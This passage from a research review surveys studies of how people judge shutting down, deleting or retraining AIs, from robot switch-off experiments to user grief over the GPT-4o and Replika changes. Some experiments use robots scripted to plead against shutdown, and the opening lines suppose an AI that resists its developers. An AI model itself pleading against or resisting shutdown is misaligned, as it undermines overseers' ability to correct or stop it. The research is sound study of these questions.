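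A hostile AI that ignores its developers would, however, also be highly autonomous, and autonomy increased concern in the conjoint experiment.

### Autonomy and sentience

In fiction, robots that become sentient usually become autonomous too. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separates the two traits in four vignette experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. When Corion was described as autonomous, it turned itself on when a cool breeze blew in and decided to read about wind instead of doing maths. When it was described as sentient, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. In every version, Corion's boss later blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

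Participants rated Corion's mind, then answered questions about AIs in general on scales from 1 to 7. The main measure of moral consideration was the average response to six statements like those in the AIMS survey. Three other statements, including one that AIs may harm future generations, measured perceived threat.

The first experiment varied only autonomy, and the second only sentience. Autonomy raised moral consideration by about 0.6 points and perceived threat by about 0.5. Sentience raised perceived threat by about the same amount. Its effect on moral consideration was about 0.3 points, just short of statistical significance.

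These two experiments didn't fully separate the features, because readers inferred features that the story didn't mention. Those who learned that Corion had feelings also rated its autonomy 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. They may have found a sentient AI threatening because they assumed it would act on its own.

The third and fourth experiments dealt with this by telling every participant about both features, in one of four combinations. Autonomy still raised perceived threat, but sentience no longer did. This may help explain why 59% of the public told Dreksler and colleagues that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous. Some of them may have imagined an AI that was out of control as well as conscious.

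Both features raised moral consideration for an AI in the fourth and largest experiment, which had 1,451 participants. Participants gave the least consideration to an AI with neither feature, and did not clearly give more to an AI with both than to an AI with one. The effects were small, with each feature accounting for about 2% of the variation in moral consideration and autonomy accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived threat.

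Across four experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, neither sentience nor autonomy consistently had the larger effect on moral consideration for an AI called Corion. Sentience had the larger effect in the third experiment, autonomy had the larger effect when the first two are compared, and the effects were about equal in the fourth. Pooling all four experiments and all the reactions they measured, Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience changes reactions more than autonomy does, with average effects of 0.90 and 0.70 standard deviations. But these averages are large mostly because of ratings of Corion's mind, and readers will naturally rate an AI as having more of a mind if the story gives it feelings, so the pooled result doesn't show that feelings matter more than independence to how people think AIs should be treated.

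They may also understate both effects, because the questions about treatment covered all AIs, and participants' views on how to treat Corion itself could have shifted more.

The results suggest that if an AI resisted its developers, its autonomy would make it seem more dangerous to people but also slightly more worthy of consideration. Autonomy had no effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested this.

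### Cruelty to a robot that feels nothing

People may also object to harming an AI because they disapprove of the person doing it. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two vignette experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, about a social robot called George. In half of the stories, Dr Richardson repeatedly stabs George's sensors with a scalpel, because he envies its creator in the first experiment and because he is bored with its upkeep in the second. In the other half, he does not harm George. The researchers also varied whether George could detect and show emotions.

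Participants rated Richardson's behaviour from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). The stabbing scored 2.3 in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, compared with about 5.1 when he did no harm. George's emotional abilities made no statistically significant difference to these ratings. In every version of the story, participants tended to disagree that George could feel pain, with average ratings below 3 on a scale whose midpoint was 4.

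Participants therefore condemned Richardson for stabbing George, even though they mostly thought the robot could not be hurt. They also judged him to be a less kind and helpful person. Some of them may have objected to what the stabbing suggested about his character rather than to its effect on George.

This seems at odds with the conjoint experiment, in which expressing emotions had one of the largest effects. The designs could explain the difference. Participants in the conjoint experiment had to choose between two AIs, so even a slight preference for the expressive one could determine their choice. Wieringa and colleagues' participants each judged a single act, and a man who stabs something with a scalpel out of envy looks bad whatever the target is. A company that retires a model to save money shows no such malice, so people's judgements might depend more on the model's apparent feelings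 in that case.

People also saw slightly more feeling in the robot when it was harmed. In the first experiment, they rated an emotional George's ability to feel pain at 2.95 on average when Richardson stabbed it and 2.61 when he did not, and the other comparisons went the same way. The study's theory is that people understand a wrong as something done by someone to a victim, so when they see a wrongdoer they tend to imagine a victim who suffers. If so, perceived feeling is partly a result of moral disapproval as well as a cause of it. Calling a shutdown "killing" might then lead some people to see more feeling in the AI.

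Wieringa and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. Among participants who gave George the same pain rating, those who read about the stabbing credited it with less of a mind overall, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers suggest that people may justify harm by denying that a victim has a mind, or may have had time to remind themselves that George was only a robot, but they tested neither idea.

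### Pausing, deleting and retraining under one word

Participants in these experiments did not have to decide whether to pause, delete or retrain an AI. One version of the Corion story included a pause, in which the assistant "remained off until they were turned on to perform a new calculation", but the researchers did not ask whether it was wrong to leave Corion off.

Some researchers ask about several acts and average the answers. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) uses four statements, which say that it would be wrong to override a robot's will, harm it intentionally, let it die when this is avoidable, or exploit it for personal gain. Participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which is the usual justification for combining them. But the answers could be just as consistent if everyone thought exploitation far worse than letting a robot die, and the average would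 not show this difference.

Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, showed 442 US residents a video of a robot and asked them to describe in their own words how people might treat robots well or badly. The mistreatment they described included damaging a robot's body and corrupting its information, which might cover some kinds of retraining.

Careful survey wording can separate some kinds of harm. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, a survey of 439 people by De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), listed a right "not to be terminated indefinitely" separately from a right not to suffer abuse. They added "indefinitely" because of an argument that cutting a robot's power is not murder if its personality resumes when the power returns. But a respondent could read "indefinitely" as either "for ever" or "until further notice", and the second would mean only a pause.

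The closest thing to a comparison of different acts comes from Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They surveyed 589 US adults, representative by sex, age and political affiliation, about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each participant rated 12 of these from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each one. Twenty were about how people treat AIs, including these:

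| What someone does to an AI | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Thank an AI assistant and treat it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| Shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 |
| Delete an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| Treat an AI with human-like intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard at will | 3.65 |
| Overload a personal AI with impossible requests to try to break it | 3.16 |
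| Be consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant | 2.82 |
| Force a personal AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse | 2.64 |
| Deliberately give an AI false training data to make it produce biased results | 1.50 |

On average, participants found it more acceptable to shut down an AI that asked to keep existing than to insult a voice assistant. This is consistent with the Vanderbilt survey, in which most students did not think it immoral to shut down a non-hostile conscious AI. It is also a reason to interpret the other experiments in this field with caution, because a feature that makes people object to "harm" may do little to make them object to a shutdown.

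However, the half-point gap doesn't show that deletion troubles people more than shutdown, because the two cases differed in other ways. An organisation shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious, while an individual deleted a companion AI that claimed to have feelings. With about 70 ratings for each case, the gap could also be partly chance. Participants may have assumed in both cases that the AI was gone for good.

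Of the 100 items, the one on false training data is the closest to retraining, and it was rated among the least acceptable. Among those who rated it, 95% called it dishonest and 57% called it risky, probably because they were thinking of the people a biased AI would mislead. The rating is therefore weak evidence about whether people think retraining wrongs the AI.

Eriksson and colleagues see a "striking paradox" in people being polite to AIs while accepting their termination, and conclude that the public regards AIs as tools under absolute human control. Neither conclusion follows. Someone can find it acceptable to thank a machine without believing they owe it thanks. Participants also rated treating a highly intelligent AI as property to discard "at will" below the midpoint, which suggests many of them see limits to an owner's control. The words "at will" may have affected this rating,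 since they imply the owner needs no reason.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that destroying an AI that is a person would normally be a serious wrong, unless there is an excuse such as self-defence, and that this excuse doesn't cover developers who destroy versions that pose no immediate and significant threat. Many people might make the same distinction between stopping an AI during an attack and deleting one as a precaution. An experiment could test this by describing the same AI to every participant and randomly varying what happens to it, whether a backup exists and why the developer acts.

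Some experiments give participants a good reason to destroy a robot. Futurism's *What if it had thoughts and feelings?* describes one in which participants had to decide whether to sacrifice a robot to save people. They were less willing when the robot seemed more human, especially when it seemed to have feelings. An AI's features can therefore affect people's judgements even when lives are at stake. However, the study can't show how much the need to save people weakened participants' objections, because that was always the reason for the sacrifice.

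## What people do when told to switch a machine off

Most people will switch off a robot when an experimenter tells them to, even if it pleads to stay on. Many hesitate first, and some leave it on if they think the choice is theirs. Researchers have often taken this reluctance as a sign that people see the machine as alive, but participants who explained their hesitation also mentioned the price of the robot, confusion about the task and suspicion that the experiment was a trick.

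### Erasing a robot's memory

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, tested whether people are slower to switch off a robot that is clever or pleasant. Participants, most of them connected with a Dutch technical university, read that they would help develop a robot's personality by playing a game with it. Afterwards they would have to switch it off with a dial, which they believed would permanently erase its memory and personality.

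Each participant then spent eight minutes alone with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat-like face that can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Together they played Mastermind, in which players work out a hidden combination of colours. The robot gave some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. An agreeable version asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion, while a disagreeable version insisted that it was its turn.

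When the game ended, the experimenter told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch off the robot. The experimenter, who was controlling the robot from another room, then made it plead with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Turning the dial slowed the robot's speech, like HAL's in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and turning it back sped it up again.

The researchers timed how long people took to turn the dial to "off" after the order. The average was 34.5 seconds for the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds for the one that was neither. It was 17.7 seconds for the agreeable robot that gave poor suggestions and 15.3 seconds for the clever but disagreeable one. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all the delay came before people began to turn it.

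Participants were told in writing that they would have to switch the robot off, but nobody pressed them to do so after it pleaded, and the experimenter would have let them leave it on. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, which erased its memory. They took about 20 seconds longer to switch off the clever, agreeable robot than the unintelligent, disagreeable one.

Even the 20-second figure is uncertain. Only eight people met the clever, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could be from about 15 to 54 seconds. The clock also ran while the robot pleaded, so a participant who politely let it finish counted as hesitating.

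Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive. They reasoned that switching off a lifeless thing can't harm it, so nobody would have a reason to spare it in return for its help. But they did not ask participants whether the robot seemed alive.

Bartneck and colleagues considered another explanation for the delay, that people may have hesitated longer over a clever robot because it looked more expensive. They point out that anyone would hesitate longer before destroying a Fabergé egg than a chocolate one, but reply that someone about to kill a horse thinks about taking a life before thinking about the price. This reply assumes that participants saw the robot as something like a horse, which is the point in dispute. A better reply is that politeness also lengthened the delay, and a polite robot need not look more expensive than a rude one.

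The cover story may have contributed too. Participants were ordered to destroy a personality they believed they had just helped to develop. That could have seemed a waste of everyone's work, especially if the personality had turned out well.

### What people think about while they hesitate

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they had hesitated. Participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, drawing it, watching it mime playing a saxophone and helping it write a shopping list. Later the experimenter gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet, and told them to give the robot "one hard hit on the head". The experimenter said that Pepper was shatterproof and would break in a way that was easy to repair.

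Nobody hit the robot. The experimenter stopped participants once they stood up to do it, and treated three protests as a refusal. Of the 65 people whose interviews the researchers analysed, only three refused, and 44 got up without protesting. Most hesitated for less than 25 seconds. When asked what they had been thinking, they gave a wide range of answers, and many gave several.

| What participants mentioned | People (out of 65) |
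|---|---|
| Taking in an unexpected and confusing task | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| Feeling torn, because they knew it was a machine but were upset | 24 |
| Surprise at the mallet, or attention to its weight | 18 |
| A connection with the robot | 16 |
| Worry that the robot might react | 13 |
| Suspicion that the instruction was a joke | 6 |
| Suspicion that it was a test of their morality | 4 |

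Participants were clearly thinking about cost, although the experimenter had told them that the robot would be easy to repair. Three wondered whether they would have to pay. This makes cost, the problem illustrated by the Fabergé egg, more serious for the iCat experiment than its designers allowed.

Some participants did hesitate because they felt for the robot. One was surprised to have become attached after "a conversation about dinner". About half the sample (33 people) spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. This category is loose, since calling a robot "she" takes much less conviction than believing it can feel pain.

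Seven people, however, spent some of the delay working out how to do the most damage. One took the word "shatterproof" as a challenge and wanted to break Pepper beyond repair. Timing the delay doesn't show whether someone was hesitating out of pity or planning the damage. Riddoch and Cross also report that the early hesitation researchers later acknowledged they had no evidence for their assumption about what the delay meant, and said they had offered it to stimulate discussion.

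People in these interviews may not have known why they hesitated, or may have been embarrassed to admit that they liked a robot. Hitting a robot also raises worries about mess, damage and flying parts that switching one off doesn't, so the counts are only a rough guide to what participants in the iCat experiment were thinking.

### A robot that asks to stay on

Every participant in the iCat experiment heard the robot plead, so the results can't show whether pleading made a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*. They analysed the behaviour of 85 people, nearly all of them students, who thought they were testing an algorithm for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week of activities with Nao and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or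 pasta.

Some participants had a social conversation with Nao, in which it joked, mentioned its coming birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. Others had a functional one, in which Nao only recorded their answers and moved on. At the end, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao then cried "Please do not switch me off!" to 43 of the participants and told them it was scared that it would not become bright again, but stayed silent with the other 42.

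Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample was small, so the true share of similar students who would leave the robot on after hearing the objection could be from about 19% to 45%. Whether the earlier conversation had been social or functional made no significant difference to the choice.

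The researchers also timed everyone who tried to switch Nao off. Unlike in the iCat experiment, they started the clock only after the robot had finished objecting, and stopped it at the first attempt.

| Earlier conversation | Average delay if Nao objected | Average delay if Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

When Nao objected to being switched off, participants delayed more than twice as long after a functional conversation as after a social one. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the longest delay after a social conversation, since participants would by then see Nao as a companion with feelings. They suggest that participants were puzzled when a machine that had only been recording answers suddenly expressed fear, and needed time to make sense of it, whereas those who had already heard about its birthday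 were used to such remarks.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Times in the slowest group varied enormously, so a few very slow people may have raised the average. The times also exclude everyone who left Nao on, who were presumably the most reluctant.

The effect of friendliness differed between the two switching-off experiments. People hesitated longer to switch off the iCat when its manner was agreeable, but a friendly conversation with Nao did not make them hesitate longer. It did make them like Nao more, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards, although they were no slower to switch it off.

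All 14 people who left Nao on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because of its fear, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

Nobody had told these participants that switching Nao off would erase anything, so without the robot's objection it looked like an ordinary pause. Part of the objection's effect may have come from making a harmless act seem permanent. One woman recalled Nao as being afraid "to not wake up again", which suggests she was thinking of something closer to death.

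### How the shutdown looks

People can also react badly to a shutdown when the machine makes no request. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robotic arm, which leaned towards the screws as if it were interested. A researcher then asked each student to turn the arm off to "prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do in robots, and the arm collapsed. For the rest, the arm slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped.

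In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse suddenly described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up did so, and most of the other 17 described it as going to sleep or returning to its place. Both groups had switched off the same arm in the same way, and both shutdowns were pauses, since nothing suggested that the arm had lost anything it needed to restart.

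Oberlender and Erel take these descriptions as proof that every participant saw the arm in human terms, which seems too strong. People call a battery "dead" without thinking it was ever alive, and one of the descriptions counted for the folding arm was that it "gently returned to its place". The students may also have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about the movement, a risk that Oberlender and Erel acknowledge.

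Still, the contrast between the groups is large, probably because the sight of a collapse upset people. Students rated the folding arm as slightly more alive than the collapsing one (3.09 against 2.68 on a five-point scale), yet its shutdown troubled them less, which counts against the idea that people dislike switching off whatever seems alive. A chatbot has no body that can slump, so stopping one would not cause this particular reaction, though a last message might have a similar effect.

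### Hurting a chatbot for money

In the AI Harm Game, Allen and Caviola tested whether people would give up money to avoid hurting a language model. Participants could earn a small bonus by making GPT-4o simulate suffering. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025), the researchers had prompted the model to act as if it were sentient. It produced a long description of its suffering, with pleas to stop, if participants harmed it, and an equally detailed expression of gratitude or relief if they did not.

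In *Moral Concern for AI*, participants harmed the model for money in an average of 1.4 out of three rounds, and they became less willing to do so as the game went on. Caviola's earlier account gives a figure of about 1.8 rounds. People therefore took the money about half the time (47% of rounds by the first figure and about 60% by the second), although both accounts present this as reluctance.

An average also doesn't show how individuals behaved. Most people might have harmed the model once or twice, or nearly half might have done it every time while the rest never did. To measure how much the suffering deterred people, researchers would also need to know how often they take the same bonus when the model replies neutrally.

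Participants thought the model had little capacity to suffer. According to Caviola, they rated that capacity at 9.5 on average before the game and 15.1 after reading the model's pleas or thanks, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to humans). Most seem to have regarded these messages as pretence. Many of those who held back said that harming the AI was "just wrong", reflected badly on a person's character or pointed to a wider tendency to harm others.

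Participants in the game could not pause or delete the model, so the results are about inflicting apparent pain, which most people also condemned in surveys. A painless deletion might trouble the same participants much less.

### Politeness and surprise

People often follow social rules with machines out of habit. Horstmann and colleagues based their predictions on the "media equation", a theory that a few cues, such as speech, are enough to make people treat a computer like a person, even if they don't believe it has feelings. For example, Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes a ball-tossing game in which participants tried to include an AI player that seemed to be left out, although they knew it was an AI.

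Politeness could explain why some of the 13 people left Nao on when it asked them to. The robot had asked for a favour, and they lost nothing by granting it. Those who said they did not want to act against its will may have meant little more than that they were being polite. But a friendly conversation should make people feel more need to be polite, and it did not significantly increase the number who left the robot on. Most of the people who explained their choice also mentioned pity.

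Good manners are an even weaker explanation when money is at stake. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found across nine experiments that people cooperated less with an AI than with another human in economic games. If people are generally willing to take advantage of a cooperative AI, those who gave up a bonus in the AI Harm Game were probably responding to the display of suffering.

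Surprise explains delays better than it explains refusals. It fits the 14.4 seconds that people took to switch off a previously businesslike Nao when it suddenly voiced fear, and the many people in Glasgow who were still taking in the instruction to hit Pepper. However, only one of the 14 people who left Nao on cited surprise as a reason. The iCat participants knew from the start that they would have to erase the robot, and all of them heard it plead, so surprise can't easily explain why they waited longer with the clever and agreeable versions. Surprise should also wear off with repetition, but players of the AI Harm Game became more reluctant in later rounds.

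### What participants think the experimenter wants

In Glasgow, 37 of the 65 participants said they had not wanted to hit Pepper but thought it was essential to the experiment. One complied to avoid being rude to the experimenter. Another said they would have refused if the experimenter had asked at home.

The strength of the instruction may matter more than what happens to the machine. Nobody refused an order to erase the iCat permanently, and only three people refused an order to hit Pepper. When the experimenter merely gave permission to switch Nao off, 30% of those who heard its objection left it on, although switching it off was much less drastic than erasing the iCat. The comparison is rough because these experiments used different robots and different people. Some participants also interpreted the permission to switch Nao off as a request. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free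 choice), participants' ratings of the wording varied widely and averaged 2.9.

An earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a man who made mistakes in a learning task. When Bartneck and other colleagues repeated one version with a robot as the learner, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding version with a human. The participants in the robot version showed compassion for the robot and discomfort, but continued when the experimenter urged them on.

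Participants can also guess, rightly or wrongly, that the researcher wants them to be kind. A robot that begs for its life is a strong hint, and there were video cameras in the room with Nao. Three people in Glasgow thought of Milgram's experiment and wondered whether their own obedience was being tested. In the AI Harm Game, anyone who suspected a test of character could look good by giving up a small bonus.

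Pressure from the experimenter may therefore hide real objections in some experiments and create false ones in others. It can't explain the whole effect of Nao's objection, because the experimenter gave all 85 people the same permission, but it could explain part of the effect if participants saw the objection as a cue to show mercy.

### Distaste for a display of pain

People can dislike a display of suffering without believing that anyone is suffering, as when they look away from a violent scene in a film. This fits the AI Harm Game well, because players who chose to harm the model had to read a long, vivid account of agony, while those who left it alone received a grateful message. After reading one account, a player might have given up the next bonus to avoid another. That would explain why willingness to harm the model declined even though belief in its suffering remained low.

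The wish to end an unpleasant display explains people's reluctance less well in the robot experiments. The iCat kept pleading until the participant turned the dial, so anyone who only wanted the pleading to end had a reason to switch it off quickly. Nao's objection lasted a few seconds and was over before participants made their choice. Those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or wanted to respect its will, and both reasons concern the robot. They may have been speaking loosely, since Horstmann and colleagues did not ask how far they believed Nao was really afraid.

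An average rating of 9.5 out of 100 also means that at least some players thought the model had some capacity to suffer, and even a slight chance of causing slight pain can be reason enough to turn down a small bonus. But the typical American in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted far more confidence than that before giving an AI any moral consideration. Either people are more cautious in practice than they say, or many of the players were protecting their own comfort or self-image.

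A modified game could separate some of these motives. Researchers could offer people money to harm the model but never show them its reply. This would remove distaste for reading the reply as a reason to refuse, so anyone who still turned down the money would have to be thinking about the model, their own character or the researchers watching them.

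## How users react when a chatbot is retired or altered

People who lose a chatbot they talked to every day often describe grief, and some compare the loss to a death. They write more often about their own loss than about any wrong done to the AI. The evidence comes from real retirements and updates, which researchers treat as natural experiments. The date of the change is usually known, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after it, although users were not randomly assigned to lose a chatbot. Many of these users had used their chatbot for months, whereas participants in the laboratory experiments had met their robot only minutes before.

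### GPT-4o and the #keep4o movement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers.

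Those subscribers did not always get the model they had chosen. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Software developers could still use an older fixed version in August 2026, so OpenAI had not deleted the model altogether.

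Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first removal using 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post for ten kinds of reliance on a chatbot. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% expressed practical dependence and 6% expressed both. Most posts (59%) received none of these codes.

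The figure for practical dependence is probably too high, because the codebook's definition includes feeling respected and understood by a chatbot. At most about 56 of the 192 posts in this group could have been coded for getting work done or relying on the model for decisions. One person who depended on GPT-4o for work called it "my partner in my creative business" and described its sudden removal as a huge blow.

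These are also percentages of posts, not people. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

Some of the anger was about having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts about choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Users were claiming rights as customers, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The link between choice and rights is only a correlation between words, and people who complain about being forced to do something are likely to mention their rights anyway.

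Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting surged at the first removal and peaked around the final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts into categories Wu had defined. About 40% of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

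| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style of conversation | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal help or a history of working together | 11% |

Users' relationship with the model was narrowly the most common reason. In posts that included a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or accept some other responsibility slightly more often (46%) than they asked it to keep or restore the model (42%). The classification is provisional. One human researcher has checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but the coding of demands has not yet had the same check.

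### Companion apps that closed or changed

The company behind Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before closing the app, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Banks questioned 58 users and found that how they coped depended on what they thought their companion was. Lai's summary of the research says that people who saw the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it could exist only inside Soulmate grieved for someone they could not get back.

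Replika's companions, by contrast, stayed available but behaved differently. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject." The company may have used filters rather than retraining the model, but users experienced a change in their companion's character either way.

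De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and about 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction.

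Evidence that the change harmed users' mental health is weaker. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a fivefold increase in the share of posts about mental health, from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those percentages refer to the same set of posts, the number rose from about 4 to about 63. The increase is real, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few such posts beforehand.

In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more, which suggests that they saw it as more than a useful product. The participants were probably unusually devoted, because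 the researchers recruited them through Replika's official channels. People can also be wrong about how they will feel.

### Whether an altered companion is the same individual

De Freitas and colleagues propose that users mourned because they thought their original companion was gone, even though a chatbot with the same name still answered them. They draw on psychological studies of how people judge whether someone is still the same person, in which people gave more weight to moral character and personality than to memories. Families of people with brain diseases showed a similar pattern. Users could therefore see a companion that has turned cold as a different one, even if it remembers everything.

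Do and colleagues summarise the Replika research as finding that the removal of erotic roleplay could make users perceive a break in their companion's identity. However, the removal is an awkward test of this idea because users had also lost a feature that many had paid for, and their companion had abruptly rejected them. A person can be heartbroken when a partner becomes cold without thinking that the partner is now someone else.

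Poonsiriwong and colleagues read posts by users, many of whom thought their companion had survived an update but could no longer get through to them. One described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and another believed that a new version of the underlying model had "possessed" an AI soulmate. A small minority thought the model and the companion were the same thing. One had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o and expected the family's GPT-5 versions to inherit all the memories, but wrote that "they wouldn't be the same beings".

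This minority view was much more prominent in the #keep4o posts. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. Lai concludes that the protesters generally saw their companion as inseparable from the model. The hashtag probably attracted people who held this view, because someone who thought a companion could move to another service had less reason to campaign for GPT-4o.

Protesters also complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running the same 14 emotionally difficult conversations five times on each of three OpenAI models. An automated scoring tool made by their company gave GPT-4o 8.73 out of 10 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, differences that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and slightly lower on avoiding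 unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how cautious the models were for a loss of empathy. But all three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and no users rated the replies. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Even if the scores are right, they don't show that the user who missed Rui was mistaken, because a new model can be as empathetic as the old one without being the same character.

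If users judge whether a chatbot is still the same one by its character, retraining it could upset them as much as deleting it does. They would still have their old conversations, but might feel that they were now talking to someone new.

### Repairable, final and chosen endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought they could undo a change tended to keep trying. They loaded old conversations into new models, looked for ways around safety restrictions and asked strangers for help. One user used archived letters and memories to revive a companion, but it would always "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

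Users who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find this easiest, even when they were strongly attached. One user, whose companion had helped them realise they were transgender, left to live more fully offline. Another set rules, including no last message and no replacement character.

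Users' reactions also depended on whom they blamed. Those who thought the company had changed their companion tried to rescue it, while those who thought the companion itself had decided to end the relationship rarely tried to reverse the decision, as though it were the companion's to make.

The causation could be reversed. People who can't let go have a motive to believe the damage is repairable, and people who delete a companion may already be ready to leave. Few of the posts described endings that users chose. The study was designed to identify patterns, not count them, so it doesn't show how many people couldn't let go.

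Do and colleagues compiled a list of 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including closures, model changes and new limits on conversation. For 19 of these disruptions, they used software to detect language associated with distress in about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They compared the 90 days before each disruption with the 14 days from its start, using discussions about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated changes in mood.

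After a typical disruption, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10%, and the odds of stressed language by about 6%. The odds of suicidal language rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the plausible range runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If the disruption cut off something the relationship relied on, such as access to the companion or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal language rose by a further 46%, though this estimate is also imprecise, with a range from about 10% to 91%.

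Practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an old model, seems to have made the loss easier at first. When a company offered none, the odds of lonely language rose by a further 49%. That difference then shrank by about 4% a day, and would disappear after about ten days at that rate. This decline fits the finding that people can come to terms with a final loss, although two weeks is too short to show whether these users did.

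Together, the two studies suggest that being able to get the chatbot back helps users at first, while false or uncertain hope of its return may prolong their grief. So a pause could be harder on users than a deletion if the company doesn't say whether or when it will end. The pause would presumably be better for the AI, if it has any interests.

Advance notice had no clear immediate effect across the 19 events, and 19 may be too few to detect one. But in an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, Kim and colleagues found that warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss.

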